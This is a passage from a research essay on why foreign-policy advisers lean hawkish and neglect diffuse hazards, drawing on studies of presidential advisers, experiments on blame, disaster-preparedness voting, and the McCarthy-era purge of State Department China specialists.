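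An adviser's office did affect the content of the advice. Schub used software to classify 5,404 statements and memos as mainly about an adversary's military or its politics, and counted words that express uncertainty. State Department officials talked more about politics and used uncertain words more often (5.6 percent of their text, compared with 5.0 percent for other agencies). Before the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, for example, Defense Department officials were confident that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island, while a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still unclear.

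These results count against the idea that agency interests make defense officials hawkish, at least in a crisis. They do not count against unequal blame, since both secretaries may fear looking soft. Schub argues that advice is honest because presidents can monitor advisers and dismiss those who mislead them. The threat of punishment may therefore improve advice when the president wants the truth, although Schub notes that Saddam Hussein's advisers were too frightened to contradict him. Schub also thinks agency interests may matter more outside crises, when presidents pay less attention. Krasner likewise argued that bureaucracies have more freedom when presidents are inattentive. Presidents are likely to spend very little time on a hazard that involves no enemy and has no expected date, so the objection about presidential control is weakest for such hazards.

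Schub left out uniformed officers, whom Richard Betts had studied in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). Betts found that officers were generally no more eager than civilians to start a war, but often wanted to use more force once the United States was fighting. Lebanon in 1982–84 fits this finding well. The State Department and White House staff wanted deeper involvement, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted. After a bombing killed 241 American military personnel in Beirut, Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Ronald Reagan's order to loosen the rules on using force, according to Karlin's summary of Saunders. Reagan withdrew the Marines in early 1984, and Weinberger stayed in office until 1987.

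This is a serious problem for the assumption that soldiers gain from war. It is a smaller problem for theories of threat inflation, because a military service can exaggerate an enemy to win a larger budget and still oppose a war that would use up its forces.

The largest test, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024), examines people rather than offices. It uses records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It estimates the hawkishness of 1,134 participants by comparing their biographies with those of foreign-policy elites who had answered surveys during the Cold War. It also codes 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative.

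Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents who heard more of it made more conflictual decisions. The expected number of such decisions was about three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish (0.42 per meeting versus 0.14). The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though with only eight presidents this is weak evidence. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents had not simply hired people like themselves, as Krasner's argument would suggest they had.

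Officials' agencies may still have mattered. In the statistical models, each additional Defense Department participant was associated with roughly 12 to 22 percent more conflictual decisions, and each additional intelligence official with about 35 percent more. These figures come from control variables, and although the models account for the agenda, such officials may have attended meetings where conflict was already likely. In *The Role of Advisors* (2025), the same four scholars treat organizational affiliation and social surroundings as factors alongside personal disposition.

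The study offers some evidence against the claim that fear silences doves. In a sample of meetings, 15 percent of advisers' statements expressed disagreement, and 64 percent of the meetings included some debate. But a hawkishness score based on biography cannot show whether fear changed the advice people gave. If fear made everyone somewhat more hawkish, the doves would still sound more dovish than the hawks, and the correlation between scores and advice would look the same. The records also leave out people who were never in the meetings, and meetings the president did not attend. Because the analysis covers decisions about adversaries, it cannot show how these advisers treated hazards that involved no adversary.

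### When advice does not reach the leader

Leaders may also shield themselves from unwelcome advice. Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), reviewed in Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), explains why. In what Jost calls integrated institutions, defense, diplomatic and intelligence officials all advise the leader and can check one another's claims. This produces the best information, but it also gives officials the means to embarrass or even overthrow the leader. Leaders who fear their bureaucracy may prefer siloed institutions, in which agencies report upward but cannot check each other, or fragmented ones, which exclude the agencies from decisions.

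Using data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, Jost found that states with integrated institutions were more likely to achieve their goals in international crises. In 1962 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, sidelined defense officials and escalated a border dispute with China into a war that India lost. In 1999 Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif approved the Kargil operation against India with no good way to check what the army told him. Mastro objects that bureaucrats usually have less clear information than Jost assumes, and that leaders can misread even good intelligence because of what they already believe.

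Jost's theory is about miscalculation rather than hawkishness, since the advice a leader shuts out could be hawkish or dovish. In the American case, some of the excluded advice was dovish. Lyndon Johnson moved decisions on Vietnam from the National Security Council to small "Tuesday Luncheons", and in 1965 he excluded Vice President Hubert Humphrey from deliberations on the war after Humphrey had opposed escalation, as Jost and colleagues recount. Humphrey remained vice president, but other advisers could see that he had been excluded for opposing escalation.

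## Experiments on voters, politicians and officials

Experimenters can study blame on a small scale by changing one detail of a story, such as whether a policy succeeded or failed, and comparing how people respond. Nobody can do this with real events, for example by rerunning 1965 with a Humphrey who favored escalation to see whether Johnson would have kept him in discussions. Most of the experiments on blame are about schools or street cleaning, which are very different from a rival's missile tests.

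### Blame for failure and credit for success

For *How Do Politicians Attribute Bureaucratic Responsibility for Performance?* (2017), Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan showed some Danish local politicians data on school performance and asked how responsible the schools' managers were for it. Seeing the data made the politicians hold managers more responsible for poor results, but not for good ones.

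A later experiment in Norway had a different result. Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2023), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, told 1,073 local politicians that schools in their municipality had done either better or worse than those in comparable neighboring municipalities, and asked them to pick the most important explanations. Across both groups, 86 percent named school staff, 61 percent parents and 44 percent regional or national government. They named school staff more often when the results were good than when they were poor, so the bureaucrats closest to the outcome got slightly more credit than blame. Telling half of the politicians that voters care a lot about school results made no difference.

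The Norwegian politicians did shift some blame to higher levels of government. Those whose party was out of power nationally pointed to higher levels more often when results were poor, while those whose party was in power nationally did so more often when results were good. Schönhage and colleagues found no sign that local parties blamed one another. They attribute this to Norway's consensual local politics and expect more blame between parties in adversarial systems such as the United States. A US president also has no higher level of government to blame, so American security officials may be more exposed to blame than Norwegian teachers.

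Citizens can also separate responsibility from punishment. In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,277 people in Germany in 2018 about street cleaning in an invented town. Half read that residents' satisfaction had fallen from 95 to 80 percent, and half that it had risen from 80 to 95 percent. On a seven-point scale, both groups held the cleaning department equally responsible (about 4.7). Respondents held the mayor slightly more responsible for the improvement (4.3) than for the decline (4.2), the reverse of what negativity bias would predict.

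The asymmetry appeared only when respondents considered consequences. They agreed more strongly that the mayor should be held to account for the decline (an average of 4.3) than that the mayor should be rewarded for the improvement (3.5). For the department, the averages were 4.8 and 4.1. People who thought an official was responsible for a decline usually wanted consequences too, whereas support for rewards depended more on their general attitudes to the public sector. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because being "held to account" for the decline could mean only having to explain it, which is a weaker demand than being "rewarded" for the improvement.

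A bigger problem is that all three experiments compare failure with success, while the argument about hawkishness depends on a comparison between two failures. To test the argument, an experimenter would tell one group that an agency had missed an attack and another that it had raised an equally harmful false alarm, then ask each group what should happen to the analysts. Negativity bias alone gives officials a reason to avoid any visible failure, including a needless war, so it predicts caution rather than hawkishness.

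### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

For diffuse hazards, the more relevant evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but did not seem to reward it for spending on preparedness. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. By this estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

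Preparedness was nonetheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total, assuming that the projects lose 6 percent of their value a year. These are averages for projects that the government chose to fund, and additional projects would probably save less. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

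Voters did not reward preparedness spending even when Healy and Malhotra looked only at projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This suggests that the lack of reward is not simply because the benefits arrive after the president has left office. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be favoring payments they receive themselves rather than overlooking prevention in particular, which would be just as discouraging for anyone hoping to win votes with precautions against a diffuse hazard.

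A lack of credit is different from a lack of blame, and election returns provide little evidence about what happens to the officials who run the programs. Healy and Malhotra also interviewed two officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose accounts suggested that the agency had moved toward relief partly because critics of its response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards. If so, the agency shifted its effort toward the work it had been blamed for neglecting. Two interviews are weak evidence, but they describe the mechanism in the argument more directly than any of the regressions do.

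*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* directly challenges the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. For this study, Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked which kind of spending should have priority, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent relief. Respondents also judged invented governors running for reelection, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

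Survey respondents may overstate how farsighted they are, so Gilens and his coauthors looked at real ballots. They found eleven statewide referendums since 1990 that legislatures had called solely on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all statewide referendums called by legislatures. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the results make widespread hostility to it unlikely.

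The two sets of results can be reconciled because survey respondents and referendum voters have just had the prevention spending described to them. In an ordinary election, few voters have heard of the levee that the government reinforced two years earlier, but many have seen the president visiting a flooded town. Voters might reward prevention if they noticed it, but they rarely notice it, so politicians would gain little from it. An official deciding whether to address a neglected hazard has to base that decision on how voters behave in ordinary elections.

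Officials may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparation. Politicians who believe this will neglect prevention even if voters would not have punished them for supporting it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Those conditions are easier to meet for floods than for loss of control of AI. The survey was about weather and disease, and most respondents had just lived through a pandemic.

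### Whether softness costs leaders support

Experiments on foreign policy more directly test the claim that looking soft is dangerous. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. They asked Americans to judge a hypothetical president who sought better relations with a foreign rival, and varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove. Respondents penalized the hawk less for conciliation.

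Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for this. Respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk proposed it, presumably because a hawk would not make concessions without good cause. They also tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, whereas they saw a dove who did the same thing as acting in character. The hawk kept this advantage whether the attempt at reconciliation succeeded or failed. In the earlier model, this means that *Bs*, the blame for misplaced softness, depends on who makes the concession as well as on how it turns out. Two presidents could judge a rival identically and make the same mistaken concession, and the one with the dovish reputation would be blamed more.

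This gives leaders a reason to acquire a hawkish reputation before they need it. Once they have that reputation, they may not act hawkishly, because a trusted hawk can compromise with less political risk. If superiors judge their staff as voters judge presidents, ambitious officials would have the same reason to be tough early in their careers. That is a large assumption, since superiors know their staff far better than voters know a president, and Mattes and Weeks did not ask about appointed officials.

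Saunders studied the same problem with Sarah Kreps and Kenneth Schultz in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), which is about arms control treaties. They argue that a dovish president has more trouble than a hawkish one persuading people that a treaty is safe, and so has a greater need for support from hawkish legislators, who can demand concessions in return. In 2010, for example, Obama promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while he was seeking Senate votes for the New START treaty with Russia. On this account, fear of looking soft need not stop a dovish president from cooperating with a rival, but it can lead the president to concede more to hawks at home, including more weapons.

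Jeffrey Friedman, who also ran the calibration study of NATO officials, offers a broader explanation in his book *The Commander-in-Chief Test* (2023), which draws on polls, survey experiments and archives from the Vietnam War to the occupation of Iraq. He argues that voters would like a president who agrees with them on policy, but care more about whether a candidate seems strong enough to be commander in chief. Candidates take hawkish positions to look strong. A voter can therefore oppose a larger defense budget and still think better of a candidate who promises one. This makes foreign policy more hawkish than most voters want.

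If Friedman is right, polls showing that the public is tired of war should not reassure a politician who wants to recommend restraint, because the public may agree with the recommendation and still think less of the politician for making it. Friedman's work is good evidence that looking weak hurts people who run for office, but it doesn't cover appointed officials.

A president who starts a war to look strong may also lose votes when the casualties mount. Healy and Malhotra cite two studies from 2007 in which military deaths hurt incumbents' chances of reelection. This political damage differs from the damage of looking weak mainly in timing. A president can look weak on the evening of a concession, while casualties come months or years after a decision to fight. A politician who discounts the future, or expects to leave office soon, would give more weight to the immediate damage.

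### Hawkish judgment without blame

People may lean toward hawkish choices even when nobody will judge them. Kahneman and Renshon's case for this rests on seven biases, most of which psychologists discovered in experiments that had nothing to do with international conflict. Some of these biases distort how people see themselves and their opponents:

- **Positive illusions** make people overrate their own abilities and prospects. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. Leaders with the same confidence in their armies will fight wars they should have avoided.
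- **The fundamental attribution error** is the bias mentioned earlier that leads people to put too much down to character. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. They mostly took the essays at face value, even when they knew that someone had told the writers which side to take.
- **The illusion of transparency** makes people think that their feelings and intentions are more obvious than they are. A government that means no harm may not realize that its military exercises look like preparations for an attack.

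Other biases make it harder to settle a dispute:

- **Loss aversion** makes a concession feel larger than an equal concession from the other side, so a fair exchange looks like a bad one.
- **Risk seeking in losses** tempts the losing side to gamble on fighting on instead of accepting a smaller but certain loss.
- **Pseudo-certainty** leads negotiators to refuse concessions that might help the opponent in some future war, as if that war were already certain.
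- **Reactive devaluation** makes a proposal seem worse because a rival made it.

Kahneman and Renshon also describe a war game that comes closer to real conflict. Players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and could spend their country's money on arms or infrastructure. Most overestimated how well they would do compared with other players, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. This link was statistically significant only for men. The players had no careers to protect, so some people evidently choose aggression even without any fear of looking soft.

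The list has limits as a theory of hawkishness. Kahneman and Renshon concede that optimism can also make people too hopeful about a peaceful settlement, and that Europeans in the 1930s would have done better to attribute Hitler's behavior to his character than to the Treaty of Versailles. They also cite research in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians did. The list gives the direction of each bias but not its strength in a real crisis, so nobody can add the biases up and compare the total with the effect of blame.

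Officials rarely decide alone, and colleagues might catch one another's errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, tested this in three large experiments on reactive devaluation, risk seeking when facing losses, and assuming that a harmful act was deliberate. Some participants decided alone, some in groups with a leader and some in groups of equals. The groups were as biased as the individuals, and having a leader made no significant difference. More diverse groups were about as biased as the others and slightly more prone to disagreement.

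These experiments make it more plausible that a whole committee could lean toward hawkish choices even if none of its members is afraid. But the participants were not officials, and their group leaders could not promote or dismiss anyone. The experiments show that discussion among equals or near-equals doesn't remove the biases. A real committee, whose members depend on the chair for their next job, might do worse.

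### How officials judge uncertain claims

Friedman's calibration study has the advantage of testing actual officials, who were attending the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. More than 90 percent of most classes took part. Fewer than 60 percent of the statements they rated 90 percent likely were true. They did better when they thought something was false, as 68 percent of the statements they gave a 10 percent chance were false. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

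The wording of the questions could have caused this lean toward false positives, so Friedman ran another experiment using pairs of opposite questions. For example, he asked some officials to estimate the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two questions should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them.

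Friedman showed half the officials a statement and the other half its opposite, and both groups tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they saw was true. This doesn't show a preference for false alarms, because officials would probably give too high a number whether they were asked for the chance that a rival is preparing to attack or the chance that it is bluffing. Friedman suggests that the bias may contribute to threat inflation, but it produces hawkish conclusions only if officials spend more time considering hostile explanations than harmless ones.

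Analysts often begin by asking whether a threat exists, as they did before the invasion of Iraq. In 2002 US intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks that organizing the work around the chance of a nuclear program may have worsened the analysts' bias toward the hypothesis they were testing. Had they begun by asking whether the tubes were for rockets, the same bias would have favored the right answer. Unequal blame could therefore skew estimates even if no one distorts them deliberately. An agency that expects to suffer for missing an attack will ask more questions about attacks, and this bias will then lead its analysts to overestimate the threat.

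A short warning can reduce some of the overconfidence. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too sure of themselves. Friedman scored everyone with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth, so lower is better. The officials who read the warning averaged 0.274 and the rest averaged 0.291, with almost all of the improvement coming from less extreme answers. Even the officials who read the warning did worse on average than someone who answered "50 percent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

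Two minutes of reading did not change these officials' career prospects, so the errors it corrected probably did not come from fear for their careers. However, Friedman tested the effect in the same survey, and it may not have lasted. The training also corrects only errors in *p*, so it would not raise a threshold that unequal blame had lowered.

### When someone will judge the advice

The experiments so far measure how people assign blame, or how they make judgments when they face no blame themselves. They don't test whether the prospect of blame changes what an adviser says. Philip Tetlock's laboratory study *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983) comes closest. Tetlock asked students for their views on affirmative action, capital punishment and defense spending. Some expected their answers to remain confidential, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative,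 or someone whose opinions they did not know.

Students who had to justify their views to someone whose politics they knew moved their stated views toward that person's. Those who didn't know the person's politics thought about the issues in more complex ways and gave more weight to opposing considerations.

If officials behave the same way, the hawkishness of their advice will depend on what they believe their superiors think. This fits Tetlock and Mellers's later warning about agencies that give policymakers the answers they want. The students risked at most an awkward conversation. Officials have more to lose, which could make the effect larger, but their expertise and professional standards could make it smaller.

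Friedman's surveys cannot settle this, because he gave officials their feedback privately, which removed most of their reason for fear. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that scored 1,514 real forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident, unlike the survey answers. Analysts who put their forecasts on record may hedge to avoid blame, but they may also do better and more careful work because they are specialists with time to think. Studies of American intelligence judgments have found overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

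An intelligence agency could run a better test by giving its analysts the same file on a rival and randomly assigning half to submit estimates under their own names and half to submit them anonymously. If analysts fear looking soft, the signed estimates should be more hawkish. The agency would also have to check which estimates were more accurate, since people may take less care over work that nobody can trace to them. None of the experiments described here made this comparison with serving officials and advice that a government was going to use.

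Neglect of diffuse hazards would be even harder to test, because an experimenter has to ask officials about a hazard to learn what they think of it, and asking draws their attention to it. The deputy in the earlier example might give a thoughtful answer to a survey question about the hazard and still file away the staff paper the next morning.

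## The "Who lost China" purge and its effect on later policy

In the early 1950s the State Department ended the careers of several of the diplomats who knew China best, after critics accused them of helping the Communists win power there in 1949. Robert McNamara and James Thomson, two officials who worked on Vietnam in the 1960s, later partly blamed this purge for the Vietnam War.

### What the China specialists reported

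During the Second World War the United States supported Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government against Japan. Mao Zedong's Communists were officially Chiang's allies, but few people who knew China expected the alliance to last. John Service, a Foreign Service officer born in China to missionary parents, toured the northwest in 1942 with a party of Chinese engineers. He heard about bribery, conscription and secret police, and that Nationalist officials privately estimated that only a quarter to a third of the taxes collected reached the government. Back in Washington in January 1943, he wrote that civil war was probable and that the Communists might be extremely hard to defeat. He urged the State Department to send officers to find out more about them.

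In an oral history published by ADST, Service recalled that Stanley Hornbeck, a senior adviser to the secretary of state, wrote "ridiculous" and "preposterous" in the margins. The embassy in China largely agreed with Service. Another officer told him that a visit to the Communists would be a terrific assignment, but that he might not want it himself, because the Nationalists would be "awfully down on" whoever went. That officer, whose career survived the 1950s, had seen the danger seven years before Senator Joseph McCarthy began his speeches about the State Department.

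Service's boyhood friend John Paton Davies reached the Communist headquarters at Yan'an in October 1944. He predicted that China's future belonged to the Communists but advised Washington not to abandon Chiang yet. John Carter Vincent, who ran the department's Office of Far Eastern Affairs from 1945, thought the Nationalists were hopelessly corrupt. O. Edmund Clubb was the last American consul general in Beijing before the post closed in 1950.

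These men correctly predicted who would win the civil war but were less reliable about what the winners would be like. According to ChinaFile's *The ‘Breaking of an Honorable Career’*, Davies later admitted that he had underestimated the Communists' commitment to their ideology. Mao allied himself with the Soviet Union in February 1950, and Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea later that year. The National Interest's *China Studies in McCarthy's Shadow*, a memoir with little sympathy for the specialists' defenders, complains that accounts of China had always played down Communist realities. It also quotes the historian Paul Johnson's view that McCarthy would have mattered little without the Korean War.

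### How a prediction came to look like disloyalty

After Chiang fled to Taiwan in 1949, his American supporters asked who had lost China. They reasoned that if Washington could have saved him, someone must have prevented it, and they suspected the diplomats who had criticized him. The writer Freda Utley claimed that a "Davies-Service clique" had almost complete control over reporting from China. Davies, one of those diplomats, complained that his accusers treated his prediction of a Communist victory as a plot to bring it about. Being right could not clear him, because a conspirator working for that victory would also have predicted it.

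Service had also talked to journalists, with encouragement from Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt who thought the press was painting too rosy a picture of China. In 1945 the FBI arrested Service on suspicion of passing classified documents to *Amerasia*, a journal on Far Eastern affairs. By his own account he was unanimously cleared, but his enemies kept bringing up the case, so his later dismissal is not a pure example of punishment for unwelcome reporting.

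McCarthy, a Republican from Wisconsin, began his campaign in February 1950 by claiming that the State Department employed large numbers of Communists, 205 in one version and 57 in another. He never published a list. Service was on a freighter to a new post in India when the ship's radio operator told him that his name was all over the news.

Under the loyalty program that President Truman created in 1947, each department had a Loyalty Security Board, and a Loyalty Review Board checked the departments' decisions. In *1950s—The McCarthy Witch Hunt*, published by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, Service says the State Department's board told him in June 1950 that it was satisfied, but each new accusation reopened his case. The government also lowered the standard of proof. At first a board needed a reasonable basis for thinking someone disloyal, but later a reasonable doubt about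 the person's loyalty was enough, and the boards had to reconsider every case under the new rule.

The department cleared Service again in July 1951, but the Review Board decided to hold its own hearing that November. One of its staff asked whether "C-C" in his old reports stood for Chinese Communists. It stood for a right-wing Nationalist faction led by two brothers named Chen. When Service read the transcript, he realized that the board had moved from considering whether he was a Communist to considering whether he had willfully disclosed confidential information. It ruled against him, and the department dismissed him in December 1951.

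Under such a system, a single adverse ruling could undo any number of earlier clearances. Davies went through nine reviews between 1949 and 1954. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of an adverse ruling (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in nine reviews would have been 61 percent.

Congress added to the pressure through Senator Pat McCarran's Internal Security Subcommittee, which questioned scholars as well as diplomats. One was the Harvard historian John King Fairbank, who could not always remember what he had said or when, and who compiled a 22-page booklet of his past statements to prepare for the questioning. He had tenure and kept his job.

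### How the four careers ended

By Service's account, the State Department planned to confront McCarthy and stood by Service almost to the end. It became much more cautious after the November 1950 elections, when Senator Millard Tydings, who had led the inquiry that rejected McCarthy's charges, lost his seat. Secretary of State Dean Acheson was already in trouble for refusing to turn his back on Alger Hiss, a former official convicted of perjury. When the Review Board ruled against Service, the department asked the White House what to do. As far as Service could learn, the White House answered that there was "too much heat" and he had to go. His wife Caroline thought officers like him were scapegoats for a larger geopolitical problem, according to ADST (2020), but Service himself did not blame the department. The Supreme Court unanimously ordered his reinstatement in 1957.

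Vincent's career declined well before anyone ruled against him. In 1951, according to Loftus's *The Exile of a China Hand*, the State Department gave up on making him ambassador to Costa Rica because the Senate would probably have refused to confirm him. It sent him to Tangier, a post that did not need Senate approval. The department's own board had cleared him, but on December 12, 1952, the Review Board recommended his dismissal. John Foster Dulles, who succeeded Acheson, lifted Vincent's suspension and then made him retire on March 31, 1953.

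The first eight reviews of Davies found no evidence of disloyalty. The ninth examined his "judgment, discretion and reliability" instead and ruled against him. Dulles dismissed him on November 5, 1954, and confirmed that the reason was his activities in China. Davies opened a furniture factory in Peru and did not get his security clearance back until 1969.

The department suspended Clubb in 1951, and its board judged him a security risk. He won his appeal early in 1952, but the department then assigned him to historical research, and he retired.

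In the earlier model of blame, an official who makes the right choice escapes blame. These cases suggest a harsher rule, in which advice that sounds soft brings blame *Bs* whether it proves right or wrong. The official then recommends firmness whenever *Bs* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *Bh*. If *Bs* is larger than *Bh*, the official always recommends firmness, whatever the evidence about the rival.

### What colleagues learned from it

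Joseph Jova, the political officer who served under Vincent in Tangier, said that officers "had to be careful" and add caveats to make their reports sound all-American. Loftus wonders whether Vincent was doing the same when he wrote of Morocco's "Commie" party in a December 1952 telegram, though the word may have been ordinary shorthand. When Dulles dismissed Davies, most fellow diplomats were embarrassed but said nothing, and the State Department's legal adviser called the department a "gutless place", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2008).

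The fear went beyond the China specialists. AFSA's *A Time of "Great Malaise"* describes repeated investigations of Charles Yost, a diplomat who had visited the Soviet Union when he was young. Charles Bohlen, a leading expert on the Soviet Union, told President Eisenhower that loyalty investigations had spread fear throughout the State Department. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) describes Eisenhower's response as effectively a shrug. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2024), the department fired more than 500 employees during the McCarthy era and the Lavender Scare, a parallel campaign against gay employees. Because that total includes people fired for being gay, it is a poor measure of punishment for soft reporting.

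Dulles's style makes it harder to isolate the effect of the purge. On his first day he told staff that he expected "positive loyalty", as Clay Risen recounts in an essay republished by Portside. The Harvard Crimson argued in 1957 that candid reporting from the field had suffered badly, but blamed Dulles's attitude to policymaking as well as McCarthyism. Officers may have written what Dulles wanted to read even without the example of Davies. The effect also seems to have weakened over time. *McCarthyism and Eisenhower's State Department, 1953-1961*, a dissertation, finds that simple anticommunist views had gained ground by 1954 but that more moderate diplomacy revived during Eisenhower's second term.

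Nobody seems to have measured how the purge changed diplomats' reporting or promotions across the service. The advisory texts that Schub analyzed start with the Eisenhower administration, when the purge was already under way, so they allow no comparison with earlier years. But such a study would now take fairly little work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to label such texts for political content, and researchers could use the same method on cables sent before and after 1950. If officers became less willing to criticize allied governments, and those who had worked with the four men changed the most, that would be good evidence of fear.

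### Whether the purge cost the government its experts

*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) is an early insider's account of how the purge contributed to the war. Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In his view, McCarthyism had stripped the Bureau of Far Eastern Affairs of its best China experts, and by 1961 it was the most rigid of the department's regional divisions. Its remaining members generally wanted to contain and isolate China. Averell Harriman took over the bureau that December and replaced some staff, but made almost no effort to bring back the exiled specialists.

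Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, took a similar view in his memoir. In *Our Government Lacked Experts...on Vietnam*, McNamara (1995) recalled that Kennedy could consult men who knew the Soviets intimately during the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody of that rank knew Southeast Asia. He attributed the gap largely to the purge of Davies, Service and Vincent. Without such people, he wrote, he and his colleagues mistook China's bellicose language for a drive to dominate the region and underestimated Ho Chi Minh's nationalism.

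Davies and Service would have been in their early fifties when Kennedy took office, a likely age for senior posts. But they were experts on China, not Vietnam. Thomson himself gives a different reason for the shortage of Vietnam specialists. The department had long treated Indochina as an offshoot of its embassy in Paris, and from 1954 it staffed Saigon largely with French speakers whose experience was European. They could talk to the urban elite but not to the peasants, a gap that would probably have existed even without McCarthy.

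The government also had more expertise than McNamara's account suggests. Prados's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* describes the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's intelligence office. Allen Whiting, who had written a well-known study of how China entered the Korean War, led its Far East division from 1962. That autumn his office correctly predicted the clashes between China and India and where the fighting would stop. But INR was tiny, with about a dozen analysts for all of Southeast Asia and, early on, only one each for South and North Vietnam.

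In at least one case, McNamara had the expert analysis he later said was missing, and tried to restrict it. In October 1963 Louis Sarris, the State Department's analyst for South Vietnam, used the American military's own statistics to show that the war was going badly. Enemy attacks had risen since July, while the numbers of prisoners, defectors and captured weapons had fallen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and McNamara sent their complaint to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. He offered to drop the matter if Rusk would confirm that the State Department did not issue military appraisals without consulting the Pentagon. Rusk gave that assurance but never enforced it.

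The purge may have removed experts senior enough to argue with cabinet members. Even this is uncertain, because Thomson observed that whenever an issue became sensitive, specialists lost access and senior generalists took over, skimming briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. If Davies had been reinstated, he might have taken part in the discussions, or he might have been another specialist whose papers nobody had time to read.

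### Whether fear silenced the analysts

Thomson thought that diplomats in the field remembered what had happened to colleagues who wrote frankly from China, and that this made them reluctant to report the strengths of the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents, or the weaknesses of Ngo Dinh Diem's government in South Vietnam. He also noted that Ambassador Frederick Nolting refused to approve such cables. Thomson knew Washington well but had spent barely three days in Saigon, so his account of motives there is secondhand. An ambassador who believed in Diem would have blocked the cables even if no one had feared reprisal.

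Analysts in Washington were much less timid. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued from 1961 that the insurgency drew its strength from South Vietnam's villages rather than from northern infiltrators, which contradicted the military and the department's own public position. In mid-1964 the CIA's estimates office told the White House that it did not expect the rest of the Far East to fall rapidly to communism if South Vietnam and Laos did. Thomas Hughes, INR's director, formally dissented from several estimates in 1964 and 1965 because he doubted that bombing would make North Vietnam give up. In September 1965 he rejected an entire estimate and attached a sixteen-paragraph alternative almost as long as the rest of the text.

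These dissents did not end careers. Sarris remained the lead analyst on South Vietnam for thirteen years, and Hughes was still running INR in 1968. Rusk favored a more aggressive policy than his analysts did, but he let them circulate their reports throughout the government. Like Service's reports on Mao's forces, theirs concluded that a Communist movement was stronger and more popular than Washington wanted to believe. But Service's accusers were looking for someone to blame for a defeat that had already happened, whereas the INR analysts were writing secret papers about a war the United States had not yet lost, under a secretary who protected them.

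Senior officials could sometimes get the answer they preferred without threatening careers or mentioning China, by changing whom the analysts consulted. Early in 1963, analysts drafted a fairly pessimistic National Intelligence Estimate on South Vietnam, and INR objected that it was not pessimistic enough. John McCone, the head of the CIA, ordered a complete rewrite based on interviews with officials who had served there, most of them from the military or the CIA's operations staff. The new version predicted great progress. Within months the agencies had to issue a much gloomier one.

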